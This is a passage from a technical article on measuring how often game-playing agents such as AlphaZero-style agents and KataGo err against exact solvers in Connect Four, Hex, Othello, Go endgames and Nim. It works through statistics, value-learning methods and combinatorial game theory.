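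The agent trained with solver labels had a higher rate, 150 of 863 lost positions (17.4%), even though it matched the solver more often. A higher rate doesn't necessarily mean worse play, because a losing player has to defend well enough to profit from the opponent's mistakes. The labels also train the agent to lose as slowly as possible. Better defence can therefore raise the rate, while better attack lowers it. Kong and colleagues accept that their figures don't support the claim that better training always reduces the number of misleading results.

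### What a win against the solver proves

Other small Connect Four agents have done much better from the opening position. In a 2026 test, coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs) had three hours to build an AlphaZero player for the game. One reportedly built a player that won seven of the eight games in which it moved first against the solver.

Each of those seven wins must have begun in the centre column, since Allis (1988) showed that the second player can at least draw after any other opening. The player must also have kept the win through every later move, because any mistake that gave it up would have let a perfect opponent draw or win. Kong and colleagues' standard agent gave up the win on its first move in at least 19 of its 60 games.

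Choosing a slow but certain win lowers the match rate but doesn't change the result of a game against the solver. The seven wins therefore don't show that this player would have matched the solver more often than Kong and colleagues' agents did.

A win shows that one sequence of at most 21 moves had no mistakes, and some of those moves involve little or no choice. If both sides play deterministically, a second game repeats the first and adds no information. Even if the eight games were independent, the 95% interval for the player's chance of winning would run from about 53% to 98%.

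The opponent's replies limit the test further. In a lost position, the solver picks a move that delays the loss as long as possible, and often there are several. At plies 5 and 17 of the published game by the agent with labels, the second player could choose any of the seven columns and lose equally slowly. Each column leads to a different position, and a solver that always breaks ties in the same way tests only one of them. An opponent that also considered moves that lose sooner could choose from even more lines.

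In Chomp, another game in the same study, Kong and colleagues' agent with solver labels played 60 full games on one board without a miss, but it missed the best move in 6 of 35 sampled positions on that board.

*AlphaZero*, a web page for a course presentation, reports that a small agent scored 50% against a perfect Connect Four solver and calls this the theoretical ceiling. An agent that moves first in half the games can't score more, because the second player always loses to perfect play. The score therefore doesn't measure how well the agent plays second. Testing that would require games that start from positions in which the second player can still win or draw.

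## Hex and Othello on small boards

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a rhombus of hexagonal cells. Each player owns two opposite sides and wins by connecting them with an unbroken chain. The game can't end in a draw, so every position is either won or lost for the player to move.

In Hex, as in Connect Four, the first player can force a win from the empty board. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow that same strategy, since an extra stone never hurts in Hex. Both players would then win, which is impossible. This proof doesn't identify a winning opening move, and finding one takes a solver.

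### How a solver proves a win

A Hex solver would take far too long if it played out every line until one side completed a chain. It can stop much earlier by looking for virtual connections, which the opponent can't break even by moving first. *Optimal Play in Hex on Finite and Infinite Boards* (2026) describes the simplest kind, the bridge, in which two stones of the same colour are separated by two empty cells that each touch both stones. If the opponent takes one cell, the player connects the stones by taking the other.

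Bridges can link up across the whole board if no two of them share an empty cell, since one opposing stone in a shared cell could attack both. *On the combinatorial value of Hex positions* (2021) shows a winning virtual connection on a 4×12 board that needs only six stones. The player can sort the important empty cells into pairs and answer an attack on one cell by playing the other. The paper doesn't claim that every virtual connection has such a pairing, and a solver may have to search for the right replies.

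Virtual connections also reduce the number of moves that the solver has to try. If the opponent needs only one more stone to complete a winning virtual connection, the player must play in one of the cells that the connection would use. If the opponent has two such threats, the player must play in a cell that both use, and has lost if they have no cell in common. On a board with 40 empty cells, this can leave only two or three moves to check.

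With these methods, computer scientists had solved every opening move in 7×7 Hex by 2003. They later solved all the 8×8 openings in less than two weeks of computing time, and finished the 9×9 openings in April 2012. In March 2013, they used a solver to show that opening in the centre wins on the 10×10 board.

Even 7×7 Hex has about 10²² positions, too many for a complete table like Böck's for Connect Four. To grade an agent, researchers therefore run a solver on each test position separately. They usually use MoHex, a program from the University of Alberta, which solves most 7×7 positions in less than a minute on average. That is fast enough for a few hundred test positions but too slow for labelling training data on a large scale, because a million positions at a minute each would take almost two years on one processor.

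### Small agents against a perfect player

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero models on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9 to measure how much computing power each board size requires. A network tiny by AlphaZero's standards, with two layers of 512 neurons and about 500,000 parameters, was enough for what Jones considers perfect play on 9×9. The fastest agent reached nearly that level in about three hours on one graphics card.

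Jones's best agents played 128 games against MoHex, which can play perfectly on boards up to 9×9. Each side moved first in half the games, so the best possible score was 50%, as in Connect Four. The agents did about as well as MoHex.

A level score leaves room for mistakes. If an agent won exactly 64 of the 128 games, the 90% interval that Jones uses would run from about 43% to 57%. A true score of 43% would mean that the agent lost one in seven of the games it should have won. Jones also counts a rating 50 Elo points below perfect play as almost perfect. By the Elo formula, such an agent scores

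$$\frac{1}{1+10^{50/400}} \approx 0.43$$

against a perfect player, which again means that it spoils about one in seven of its won games. The estimate improves if the wins are counted by colour. An agent that won all 64 of the games in which it moved first would have, with 95% confidence, less than a 5% chance of losing such a game.

The matches also begin on an empty board, where an agent can choose an opening it plays well, so the score reveals little about how well it plays the positions it avoids. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), which used Jones's trained agents to study the Hex concepts such networks learn, mentions anecdotal evidence that AlphaZero masters concepts only partially.

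According to Jones's fit, perfect play requires about seven times as much training compute each time the board grows by one row and one column. Search can replace some of that training. On a 9×9 board, an agent trained with ten times as much compute reached the same rating with about one fifteenth of the search compute, until the search was down to a single position. Small agents can do so well in Hex partly because a few hours of training on one graphics card is a lot for a board of this size.

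Another group, at the University of Alberta, trained AlphaZero agents for 6×6 and 8×8 Hex and tested them on positions where MoHex had proved the winning moves. The agents improved faster on this test when their training games started from varied, prescribed openings. This fits the concern about testing only from the empty board, since an agent that chooses its own openings sees fewer kinds of position.

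### Learning values without tree search

Boige and colleagues tested their agents on 7×7 Hex and Connect Four in much more detail. They compared AlphaZero with approximate value iteration (AVI), a simpler method that does no tree search during training.

AVI trains a network to predict only the value of a position. To get a training target for position $s$, the program looks one move ahead, evaluates every resulting position with the current network, and takes the best result:

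$$y(s) = \max_a\,\bigl[-V_\theta(f(s,a))\bigr]$$

Here $V_\theta$ is the network's prediction, and finished positions keep their exact scores. This is the rule that defines the game-theoretic value, with the network's estimate in place of the true value. Correct values spread backward from the end of the game, much as they do when a program builds a tablebase, but the network has to generalise because training covers only a small part of all positions.

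Suppose three moves lead to positions that the network rates at −0.9, 0.2 and 0.7 for the opponent. These are worth 0.9, −0.2 and −0.7 to the player, so the target is 0.9. The target stays 0.9 even if the player then makes the worst move and loses. AlphaZero would instead use the loss to train its value head toward −1 for the same position.

AVI can therefore explore without spoiling its training targets. In Boige and colleagues' experiments, it made a random move 30% of the time during training and otherwise chose the move with the best value one ply ahead. In tests it always chose the move with the best value, which Boige and colleagues call greedy play.

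The disadvantage is that the network learns from its own predictions, so mistakes can feed back into training. Such methods sometimes become unstable, with values that grow increasingly far from the truth. That didn't happen in any of the 20 training runs for either game.

Boige and colleagues suggest that alternating turns may help keep errors from building up. Taking the maximum of several noisy estimates tends to pick one that is too high. If this adds 0.1 on average at every step, the error in a task with a single decision-maker could grow from 0.1 to 0.2 to 0.3 as the values move back from the end. In a game, an estimate that is 0.1 too high for one player is 0.1 too low for the other, so the next step would bring the error back to zero. Boige and colleagues didn't test this hypothesis separately.

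### The experiments in Connect Four and Hex

Both methods used the same network body and data-collection rules, and both updated the network 2.4 million times. The published settings imply about 154 million self-play positions per run. In Connect Four, that is at least 3.6 million games, compared with 14,000 for the standard agent of Kong and colleagues. The remaining mistakes are therefore unlikely to be due to a shortage of games.

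| | Connect Four | Hex (7×7) |
|---|---|---|
| Positions for value error and regret | 1,500 from random play, 1,500 from near-perfect play | 445 from random play |
| Openings for games against the solver | 406 | 128 |
| AlphaZero simulations per move | 32 to 512 | 32 to 512 |
| Positions AVI evaluates per move | at most 7 | at most 49 |
| AVI training time | about 2 hours | about 20 hours |
| AlphaZero training time | about 3 hours to 2 days | about 20 hours to 4 days |
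| AVI's score against AlphaZero with 512 simulations | −0.09 ± 0.04 | 0.38 ± 0.09 |

The training times are only a rough guide because the runs used different machines.

AVI learned more accurate values than AlphaZero in both games, and the gap grew during training. AlphaZero's values improved with more simulations, but were still less accurate than AVI's even with 512. Boige and colleagues found that AVI's advantage in value error in Connect Four was mostly consistent across game phases and difficulty levels.

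When choosing moves in Connect Four, AVI had a regret and an error rate against the solver close to those of the strongest AlphaZero agents. In Hex, both were lower for AVI than for AlphaZero at every search budget.

Hex has no draws, so every mistake is a blunder that turns a win into a loss and loses exactly 2 points. Regret is therefore twice the error rate per decision.

The 445 Hex positions are a small sample. If an agent erred in 5% of them, the 95% interval for its error rate on similar positions would run from about 3% to 7%. Boige and colleagues' confidence intervals cover only variation between training runs. Comparisons between agents are more reliable because all of them faced the same positions.

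### What the direct match implies

The direct match shows more concretely how often AlphaZero failed in Hex. AVI scored 0.38, where positive scores favour AVI. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, AVI won about 69% of the games. If the two agents also played every opening from both sides, as Boige and colleagues had them do in their later Othello and Go matches, each agent started half of its games from a won position.

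Let $a$ be the share of its won openings that AlphaZero loses, and $b$ the share that AVI loses. AVI's score is then

$$\frac{a + (1-b)}{2} - \frac{(1-a) + b}{2} = a - b$$

A score of 0.38 means that $a$ is at least 0.38, even if AVI never makes a mistake. On these assumptions, AlphaZero with 512 simulations lost at least 38% of its theoretically won openings. If a game required 20 independent decisions, an error rate of 2.4% per decision would produce that loss rate.

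This looks much worse than Jones's result on the larger 9×9 board, although the two networks are close in size. Boige and colleagues' Hex network has roughly 400,000 parameters, judging by its layer sizes, and Jones's has 500,000. But the starting positions probably differ. Boige and colleagues start their games against the solver after two prescribed plies, which may lead to positions that an agent would avoid if it chose its own opening. Jones also allowed up to a billion training samples on 7×7, about six times as many as Boige and colleagues, and used a modified search with a much lower exploration constant (1/16 instead of 3).

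Some of AlphaZero's mistakes may also come from randomness in its play. During testing, Boige and colleagues had it choose each move with a probability proportional to the move's visits raised to the fifth power. If a correct move gets 60% of the visits and a mistake gets 40%, the agent plays the mistake about 12% of the time. With a 90% to 10% split, it almost never does. The agents also added a small amount of noise to the policy before searching. Boige and colleagues report that these test settings improved performance over the noisier ones used in training, but AVI plays greedily, without this randomness.

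Connect Four has at most seven legal moves, so 512 simulations are enough to search several moves ahead along each promising line. An empty 7×7 Hex board has 49 legal moves, so a search of 32 simulations leaves at least 17 untried, whereas AVI checks every move once. This difference may explain why AVI did so well against AlphaZero in Hex but slightly worse in Connect Four.

### Putting AVI's values into AlphaZero's search

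Boige and colleagues tested how much AlphaZero's value head contributed to its mistakes by replacing its value predictions with AVI's while keeping its policy and search the same. The error rate fell in both games at every search budget, and since only the values had changed, the improvement must come from them.

In Connect Four, Boige and colleagues also removed the policy and used each value function in a plain fixed-depth search. Searching deeper helped both, but AVI's values still gave better play. They conclude that AlphaZero depends more on its policy-guided search to make up for less accurate values. Leela Chess Zero showed the same weakness in individual chess positions, where a wrong value estimate led a long search away from the correct move.

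The swap also improved agents that Boige and colleagues hadn't trained. The Othello and 9×9 Go agents from MiniZero, a public collection of AlphaZero-style agents, played better with AVI's values at the same budget of 200 simulations. But AVI's greedy play still lost to MiniZero's normal search in both games. Each test used all 54 positions after three plies in Othello and all 81 after one ply in Go, with each agent playing both sides. These tests didn't use the solver, so they show which agent is better but don't measure how far either is from perfect play.

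Boige and colleagues ran another check on F-Games, which are artificial, randomly generated game trees. The starting position has a known value, and later positions get values consistent with it. From a won position, for example, at least one move leads to a loss for the opponent, and the other moves get random values. The researchers tested trees 20 plies deep with 2 moves per position, 10 plies deep with 5 moves, and 5 plies deep with 20 moves.

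AVI's values were more accurate in all three kinds of tree. Its advantage in choosing moves was smaller in the deep, narrow trees, where AlphaZero's search could compensate for inaccurate values. The rules that generate the trees also make a random move more likely to keep a win when there are fewer moves to choose from. The chance is about 67% with 2 moves and 37% with 20, so agents have less room to differ in the narrow trees.

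### Why AlphaZero's values were worse

The swap shows that AlphaZero makes fewer mistakes with better values, but not why its own values were worse. At least three differences between the methods could be responsible.

One cause of error is the training target. Suppose a won position requires five precise moves in a row, and the search gives the correct move 95% of its visits each time. An agent that plays the most visited move always wins. But during training, Boige and colleagues' AlphaZero draws its moves in proportion to the visits, so it keeps the win in only $0.95^5 \approx 77\%$ of its games. If it loses the others, the value head learns about 0.55 for a position worth 1. AVI avoids this problem because its target doesn't depend on which move the player makes next.

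Some of AVI's advantage on the Hex test positions may also come from having seen more positions like them in training. All 445 test positions came from random play, and AVI's many random moves in training take it to positions that stronger play would never reach. AlphaZero also explores in training, but it chooses among moves that its search has visited. AVI's advantage in the direct match is harder to explain this way.

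Another difference is that AlphaZero's network predicts both moves and values from the same body, while AVI's network predicts only values. When Boige and colleagues combine AlphaZero's policy with AVI's values, they use two full networks instead of one. A useful control would be to train a separate value network on AlphaZero's game results and use it in the search. If it did as well as AVI's, the shared body would explain why AlphaZero's values are weaker. If it didn't, the more likely cause would be the game results or the choice of positions.

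In *Value targets in off-policy AlphaZero*, Willemsen, Baier and Kaisers had already proposed changing AlphaZero's training target from game results to greedy backups. Their version keeps the tree search, so it could help separate the effect of the target from the other differences between AlphaZero and AVI.

Inaccurate value predictions don't always lead to bad moves. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) tested AlphaZero in tic-tac-toe, where every legal position is easy to check. The agent quickly learned to play optimally, yet many of its value predictions were wrong, some with a squared error above 3.5. In a won position with a true value of +1, an error that large means the network predicted a value below −0.87, or an almost certain loss. The agent could still play perfectly if such positions rarely came up or if the policy and search found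 the right move anyway.

Boige and colleagues used small, simple networks for Connect Four and Hex that treat the board as a flat list of cells. AlphaZero.jl uses a convolutional network, which detects the same local patterns everywhere on the board. Its Connect Four agent performed about as well as Boige and colleagues' best AlphaZero agent. AlphaZero.jl's standard recipe uses only 75,000 games, so the convolutional network may have made up for much less training.

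These agents always give a position and its mirror image (for Hex, the board rotated by a half turn) the same evaluation, because the program feeds both into the network and averages the outputs. This removes a source of mistakes present in Leela Chess Zero, which can evaluate the two differently.

### Othello has oracles but few tests

Othello players place discs on a square board and turn over any opposing discs caught in a line between the new disc and another of their own. The player with more discs at the end wins. The game suits exact testing because positions can't repeat and every game has a final score.

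Standard 8×8 Othello has about 10²⁸ possible positions. In *Othello is Solved*, Hiroki Takizawa reports that perfect play leads to a draw, and gives a complete game in which both sides play perfectly. If either player deviates from that game, Takizawa's software is supposed to secure at least a draw for the other. This weak solution doesn't cover every position an agent might reach, and three years later Boige and colleagues still treated Othello as a game without exact values for testing. The claim also depends on a very large computation, which someone else could best confirm by repeating it with independent software.

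More complete values are available for the 6×6 board. *Semi-Strongly solved* describes how to compute them on a single workstation with 128 GB of memory, for a large region of positions that allows one player to deviate from perfect play in any way. An agent's games against a perfect opponent should stay within this region, but games against itself might leave it because both players can make mistakes.

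Researchers have rarely published tests of trained Othello agents against exact values, and usually compare them with other programs instead. In *AlphaDDA* (2021), for example, an AlphaZero agent for 6×6 Othello reached an Elo rating of 1960, while the best conventional tree-search program reached 1681. By the Elo formula, AlphaZero should score about 83% against that program, but this doesn't show how often it turns a won position into a draw or loss.

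The same problem appears on the 8×8 board in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026). An AlphaZero agent built with Pgx, a library of game simulators, scored 58% against the library's baseline agent and 87% against a public AlphaZero agent. But a random player scored 3% against the first agent and 0% against the baseline. If the starting position is a draw, as Takizawa reports, the first agent made at least one mistake in every game it lost to the random player. The number of these losses is unclear because the scores count a draw as half a win.

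A proper test would be easy on a 4×4 board. The four centre cells always have a disc of one colour or the other, and each of the 12 outer cells is black, white or empty. Counting whose turn it is, there are at most

$$2 \times 2^4 \times 3^{12} \approx 17 \text{ million}$$

positions, fewer than Haque and colleagues tested in four-piece chess endgames. A program could solve all of them and check an agent's move in every one. The agent might then simply have memorised most of the game, so a good result on 4×4 would say little about larger boards.

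For 8×8 Othello, evaluators could use late positions. *OLIVAW* (2021) notes that the best programs examine every possible continuation once 20 to 30 moves remain, and so play the rest perfectly. Evaluators could take positions at that stage from the agent's own games, expert games and random play, then use such a program to compute the value of every legal move. As in the chess tests, they should leave out positions where the choice of move can't matter. This wouldn't test the opening or middlegame, where mistakes may be more common.

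The evaluators would also have to decide whether a move that only reduces the margin of victory counts as an error, as it did in the Awari test. An agent trained only to win gets no more reward for winning by ten discs than by two. Separate figures for moves that worsen the result and for discs lost would show whether the agent's errors change the outcome or only the margin.

Measuring how often a strong agent errs would require a large sample of positions. An agent that makes one mistake per thousand decisions would make one or two on average in 1,500 positions, and might easily make none. In 100,000 positions it would make about 100 mistakes, enough to group them by the number of empty cells and see whether they become rarer as the agent's search gets closer to the end of the game.

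## KataGo in Go endgames that can be solved exactly

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19×19, and capture opposing stones by surrounding them. Under Japanese rules, a player scores one point for each captured stone and each empty point of enclosed territory. White usually gets extra points, called komi, to compensate for moving second.

Captures in chess eventually leave few enough pieces for a tablebase to cover, but Go players keep adding stones. *Combinatorial Analysis of Go Endgame Positions* (McMillen, 2010) gives the number of legal positions on the full board as about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰. Researchers have solved Go on very small boards, such as 5×5, but a table of late positions on the full board would be too large to build. Some late positions do have a structure that a solver can exploit, and researchers at the University of Alberta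 have used these to test KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program.

### How a solver divides the board

Towards the end of a game, both players have stones that the opponent can no longer capture. These safe stones often separate the remaining open areas, so a move in one area can't change the score in another. *Experiments in Computer Go Endgames* (Müller and Gasser, 1996) describes a program that analyses each area separately, then combines the results using combinatorial game theory, the mathematics of games made up of independent parts.

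The score in an open region depends on who moves first, and a player may move there twice in a row if the opponent plays elsewhere in between. The theory therefore records both players' options rather than a single number. The expression {3 | 0} stands for a region where Black can move to secure 3 points or White can move to leave Black with none. In {{10 | 0} | −1}, White can move to gain a point. If Black moves first, Black threatens to secure 10 points with another move, and White can reply to prevent this.

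In *Decomposition Search*, Müller (2000) reports that decomposition search examined 48 positions for a problem with six regions and 20 open points, while a conventional search of the whole board examined about 464 million. On a 19×19 board with 29 regions, decomposition search found a perfect sequence of 62 moves in 1.1 seconds.

The method doesn't work when regions affect each other. It also has trouble with ko, a situation in which the players could keep recapturing single stones forever. The rules forbid immediate recapture, so a player may first have to make a threat elsewhere, which makes the regions affect each other. Müller and Gasser's program can sometimes handle this by calculating the value twice, once as if Black won every ko and once as if White did. If the two values are the same, the ko doesn't affect the result.

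### Why the largest gain can be the wrong move

To compare moves in different regions, the solver uses the incentive of a move, which is the improvement it makes for the player:

$$\text{Black's incentive} = G^L - G \qquad\qquad \text{White's incentive} = G - G^R$$

Here $G$ is the region before the move, $G^L$ the region after a move by Black, and $G^R$ the region after a move by White. Müller and Li explain in *Locally Informed Global Search for Sums of Combinatorial Games* that incentives are games, not numbers, so two of them may be impossible to rank. But if one move's incentive is at least as large as every other move's, that move is optimal and the solver doesn't need to search the whole board.

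Suppose it is Black's turn and only the two regions described above remain.

| Black's first move | What follows | Black's final score |
|---|---|---|
| Takes 3 points in {3 \| 0} | White takes a point in the other region | 2 |
| Threatens 10 points in {{10 \| 0} \| −1} | White stops the threat, then Black takes the 3 points | 3 |

Taking 3 points is the larger immediate gain, but it gives White time to take a point elsewhere. Black loses nothing by making the threat first, because White has to answer it. If Black needs 3 points to win, taking the 3 points first loses the game. The threatening move has the larger incentive, so the solver correctly chooses it.

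A simpler measure is a region's temperature. *The Economist's View of Combinatorial Games* (Berlekamp, 1996) defines it through auctions in which the players bid for the next move. The temperature is 1.5 in {3 | 0} and 1 in the other region, so a player who always moves in the region with the highest temperature gets this example wrong. In Müller and Li's tests with 12 randomly generated regions, a player following this rule lost an average of 1.7 to 2 points per game against a perfect player.

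Sometimes neither of two incentives is larger, and the best move depends on the rest of the board. With only {5 | 0} and {{6 | 2} | 0} left, Black gets 6 points by starting in {{6 | 2} | 0} and 5 by starting in {5 | 0}. If {4 | 0} is also left, Black gets 6 points by starting in {{6 | 2} | 0} and 7 by starting in {5 | 0}. In such cases, the solver has to search.

### The puzzles and the networks

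The puzzles come from *Mathematical Go*, a 1994 book by Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. It contains 22 endgame problems in which White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play, so a one-point mistake by White loses the game.

In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) tested KataGo on these problems and on modified versions with the same endgame values, in which safe stones separate the regions clearly enough for the solver to recognise them. They then had the solver play out nine of the modified problems against itself and kept the resulting 126 positions, which they call "perfect games." Another 371 positions come from simplified versions of problem C.11, which has 29 regions. They made these versions by turning some of the regions into finished territory. The solver listed every optimal move for both of these larger sets. Husna's master's thesis behind the paper, *Analyzing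 KataGo* (2024), describes the same experiments in more detail.

KataGo follows AlphaZero's method with several improvements, such as training its network to also predict the final score and who will own each point on the board. Husna and Müller compared a strong network (18 blocks of 384 channels), which was among the best available in October 2022, with a weak one (6 blocks of 96 channels). The two networks' self-play ratings are about 13,489 and 7,098, which aren't comparable with human ratings.

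KataGo has a much better claim to superhuman strength than the small agents tested in Connect Four and Hex. In an interview Lantz published in *go lives* about KataGo's match against Shin Jinseo, the top human player, the interviewee calls KataGo "100% superhuman." As with Leela Chess Zero, that judgement doesn't necessarily apply to the raw policy or to a search of only 100 visits (KataGo's term for simulations).

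### How often KataGo found an optimal move

The table shows match rates, averaged over five runs.

| Set | Positions | Weak, raw policy | Weak, 100 visits | Strong, raw policy | Strong, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 40.0% | 43.6% | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Modified problems | 22 | 35.5% | 40.9% | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Perfect games | 126 | 78.4% | 84.0% | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Simplified C.11 | 371 | 95.8% | 97.4% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

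In the original and modified problems, White is to move in a won position, so any move that doesn't preserve the win is a mistake. With 100 visits, the strong network still made such a mistake in about a quarter of the problems.

The larger sets are easier because their positions often have between 4 and 10 winning moves, while most of the original and modified problems have only one or two. Regions also get settled as a game goes on, which leaves fewer choices. When Husna sorted the positions by the number of unsettled points, the strong network made errors only in the larger endgames, but the weak network's raw policy missed the only winning move in a position with just three unsettled points.

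The misses in the larger sets are also not all mistakes that change the winner. The players alternate in the solver's games, so Black is to move in about half of the 126 positions. Black has already lost in these, so a bad move loses a point but can't change the winner. With 100 visits, the strong network missed 2.2 positions on average. Even if all of these were on White's turns, it would have made a mistake in only about 3.5% of the positions where one could change the winner.

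Both networks failed on one of the C.11 positions at every search budget the researchers tried. Because it was Black's turn, the failure affected only the size of the loss.

Husna and Müller also checked whether KataGo chose the move with the best incentive in positions where one incentive dominates. With 100 visits, the strong network chose that move in 85.0% of the perfect-game positions and 73.8% of the simplified C.11 positions. Its moves kept the best possible score, the ordinary standard of correctness, in 97.6% and 100% of the same positions. The perfect-game figures are approximate because the thesis gives a total of 126 positions but counts 125 with a dominating incentive and 8 without, which add up to 133.

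The researchers suggest that KataGo concentrates on finding any win rather than on small differences between moves. But most of the moves that failed the incentive test also kept the best possible score, so even an agent trained only to maximise its score would have no reason to avoid them. They are worse in principle because the same local choice would lose points in some other position.

### The matches against the solver

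Husna started matches from 120 of the perfect-game positions, leaving out the smallest endgames. With perfect play, White wins each of them by half a point. Playing as White, the solver won all 120 matches and KataGo won 109 (90.8%). KataGo also won all 333 matches it played as White from the simplified C.11 positions. The thesis and the later talk by Haque and colleagues give KataGo's search budget in these matches as 100 visits, but the paper gives it as 500.

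If the 120 matches were independent, the 95% interval for KataGo's success rate would run from about 84% to 95%. The real uncertainty is greater because the starting positions come from only nine games. Suppose KataGo misplays the position after eight plies of one of these games. It will then lose every match that reaches that position, whether the match starts there, at the beginning, or after two, four or six plies. The 11 losses may therefore come from only a few misplayed positions.

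Husna and Müller found that KataGo had trouble with long corridors of similar value, even in some simple endgames. A corridor is a narrow strip of territory open at one end. Its owner can close it, or the opponent can push in and reduce it step by step. KataGo also often preferred a simple capture to a slightly more valuable move elsewhere. The researchers give examples of this but don't report how many of the 11 losses fit the description.

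Two short corridors show why such positions are hard. Suppose one has the value {2 | 0}, the other has the value {3 | {2 | 0}}, and it is Black's turn. If Black closes the shorter one for 2 points, White pushes into the longer one, and Black closes that for 2 more, for a total of 4. If Black closes the longer one for 3 points, White reduces the shorter one to 0, and Black gets only 3.

Closing either corridor gains exactly one point under the usual way of averaging a region's value. The order of the moves still determines who gets the last point, which decides the winner in a game with a half-point margin. A network that has learned only the approximate size of each move can easily get the order wrong.

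### When more search made things worse

Husna and Müller repeated the tests with searches of 100 to 102,400 visits, doubling the number each time. The weak network improved steadily, but with 102,400 visits it still solved only about 60% of the original and modified problems, which is about as well as the strong network did without search.

The strong network improved at first, then began to make more mistakes as the search grew. In four-piece chess endgames, by contrast, Leela Chess Zero made fewer mistakes with each doubling of the search. The evidence that the strong network got worse is limited, because each of the 22 problems counts for 4.5 percentage points, and Husna reports that success rates varied by 20% to 30% between runs. Still, 1,000 times as much search didn't bring the strong network close to perfect play on these problems.

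In the modified version of C.11, White has four winning moves: G13, L4, P9 and Q17. KataGo's policy gives them about the same probabilities as several losing moves, and with small searches KataGo favours the losing moves. After 1,600 visits, the value of P9 rises and KataGo selects it. With a deeper search, that value falls again and KataGo switches to C5, which loses.

The estimated chance of winning stayed high for the losing moves, so the search had little basis for distinguishing them from the winning ones. Leela Chess Zero also abandoned correct moves in some chess positions, but an even longer search usually corrected the error in those cases.

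KataGo never solved the original version of problem C.3, even with 200,000 visits. The policy network gives K1, the only winning move, a probability of about 10%, and gives three losing moves 35%, 17% and 11%. The search estimates White's chance of winning at 30% to 34% for each of these four moves, or a value of about −0.36 on a scale from −1 to 1, although K1's true value is +1. After 25,600 visits, almost all further search goes to F11, one of the losing moves.

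KataGo overestimates the losing moves in C.11 and underestimates the winning move in C.3. In both, it gives good and bad moves nearly the same value, so small changes in its estimates can decide which move it plays.

More search can't easily correct this when the game is as far from over as in C.11, where the perfect line is 62 moves long. KataGo searches the whole board instead of calculating an exact value for each region as the solver does.

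### How closely the puzzles resemble real games

Müller lists reasons for and against treating such puzzles as real Go. The local positions are realistic and have the same values as in a game. But the regions are completely independent, all the territory is safe, and there is almost no ko. In a real endgame, players may still be fighting over the safety of a group while counting the smaller moves.

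The artificial walls in the modified problems don't seem to explain KataGo's errors. With 100 visits, the strong network solved an average of 16.2 of the 22 original problems and 16.8 of the modified ones. The difficulty more likely comes from the problems themselves, which were composed to have a half-point margin and, in most cases, only one or two winning moves. KataGo's error rate on them therefore can't show how often it gives up a win in its own games.

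The puzzles are hard for people too. According to Husna, Berlekamp set up a plausible endgame position, beat a Japanese champion from it, then switched colours and won again. Husna and Müller didn't test human players on the 22 problems, so KataGo's failures don't show that it plays endgames worse than a professional.

A more representative test would use late positions from KataGo's self-play games, ideally with separate results for close games, but these positions are difficult to label. Frejlak trained a network on such games to predict the best local moves, using KataGo's own network to divide the board into regions. Its predictions could serve as labels, but they would be estimates, and KataGo's errors could affect them.

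Very small boards can be solved exactly without dividing them into regions. *Revisiting 5x5 through the lens of KataGo*, a personal web page, compares KataGo with one optimal 5×5 game. KataGo's choices match most of the moves, but at the fourth it rates an alternative 1.5 points higher than the move played. One game is far too small a sample to estimate an error rate.

### Winning and scoring

KataGo learns mainly to win, with a smaller weight on the score, while the solver looks for the best possible score. These aims differ when a player has points to spare, because someone ahead by ten can lose one and still win. Müller and Gasser note that proving a win is often much easier than finding optimal play, and human experts take advantage of this in tournaments when they are short of time.

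When White is to move in one of these half-point puzzles, losing a point loses the game, so winning and maximizing the score require the same play. KataGo's failures in the original and modified problems are therefore failures even by its own objective, though that objective may help explain them. In self-play games with larger margins, a one-point error in a corridor doesn't change the winner, so the network gets only a weak signal that the move was wrong. Testing this explanation would require training networks that differ only in how heavily they weight the score.

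When Black is to move, only the score distinguishes the moves, so KataGo's misses may simply reflect the lower weight it gives to points.

### Opponents trained to beat KataGo

KataGo also loses to programs trained to exploit it. Husna cites results by Wang and colleagues, whose adversaries won more than 99% of games against KataGo without search and more than 97% against KataGo with enough search to be superhuman. Haque and colleagues describe two kinds of attack. One took advantage of a programming oversight that made KataGo pass when it was far ahead, even though passing lost the game immediately, and this was easy to fix. The other, the cyclic attack, exploits KataGo's failure to recognise when it is being surrounded. These defeats show that a superhuman program can make enormous mistakes in unfamiliar positions. But the 97% win rate doesn't measure how often KataGo makes mistakes, because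 the adversary steers the game towards a weakness and may need only one large mistake to win. Ordinary opponents may rarely or never reach such positions.

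## Nim and Chomp, where the winning rule is global

In an impartial game, both players have the same moves in every position, unlike in chess, Go, Hex and Connect Four, where each player has their own pieces. Normally, whoever makes the last move wins. In Nim, the standard example, players take turns removing one or more counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

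Charles Bouton published a complete solution to Nim in 1901. Anyone who knows it can play perfectly with pencil and paper, so an agent can at best match them. *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (Riis, 2024) reports that Harvey Friedman asked in 2017 whether an AI system could discover perfect Nim play without being given the strategy.

### Grundy numbers and a position with three heaps

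Every position $s$ in an impartial game has a Grundy number:

$$G(s) = \operatorname{mex}\{G(s') : s' \text{ is one move from } s\}$$

Here mex means the smallest non-negative whole number missing from the set. A position with no moves has Grundy number 0. A heap of three counters can become a heap of two, one or none, with Grundy numbers 2, 1 and 0, so its Grundy number is 3. By the same reasoning, a heap of $n$ counters has Grundy number $n$.

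A position with Grundy number 0 is lost for the player to move, because every move leads to a position with a nonzero number. Any other position is won, because at least one move leads to a position with number 0.

When a game consists of separate parts, the Grundy number of the whole is the exclusive-or of the parts' numbers. To calculate it, write the numbers in binary and put a 1 under each column with an odd number of ones and a 0 under the others. In Nim, the result is called the nim-sum. With heaps of 3, 5 and 6, the calculation looks like this:

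| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Nim-sum | 0 | 0 | 0 |

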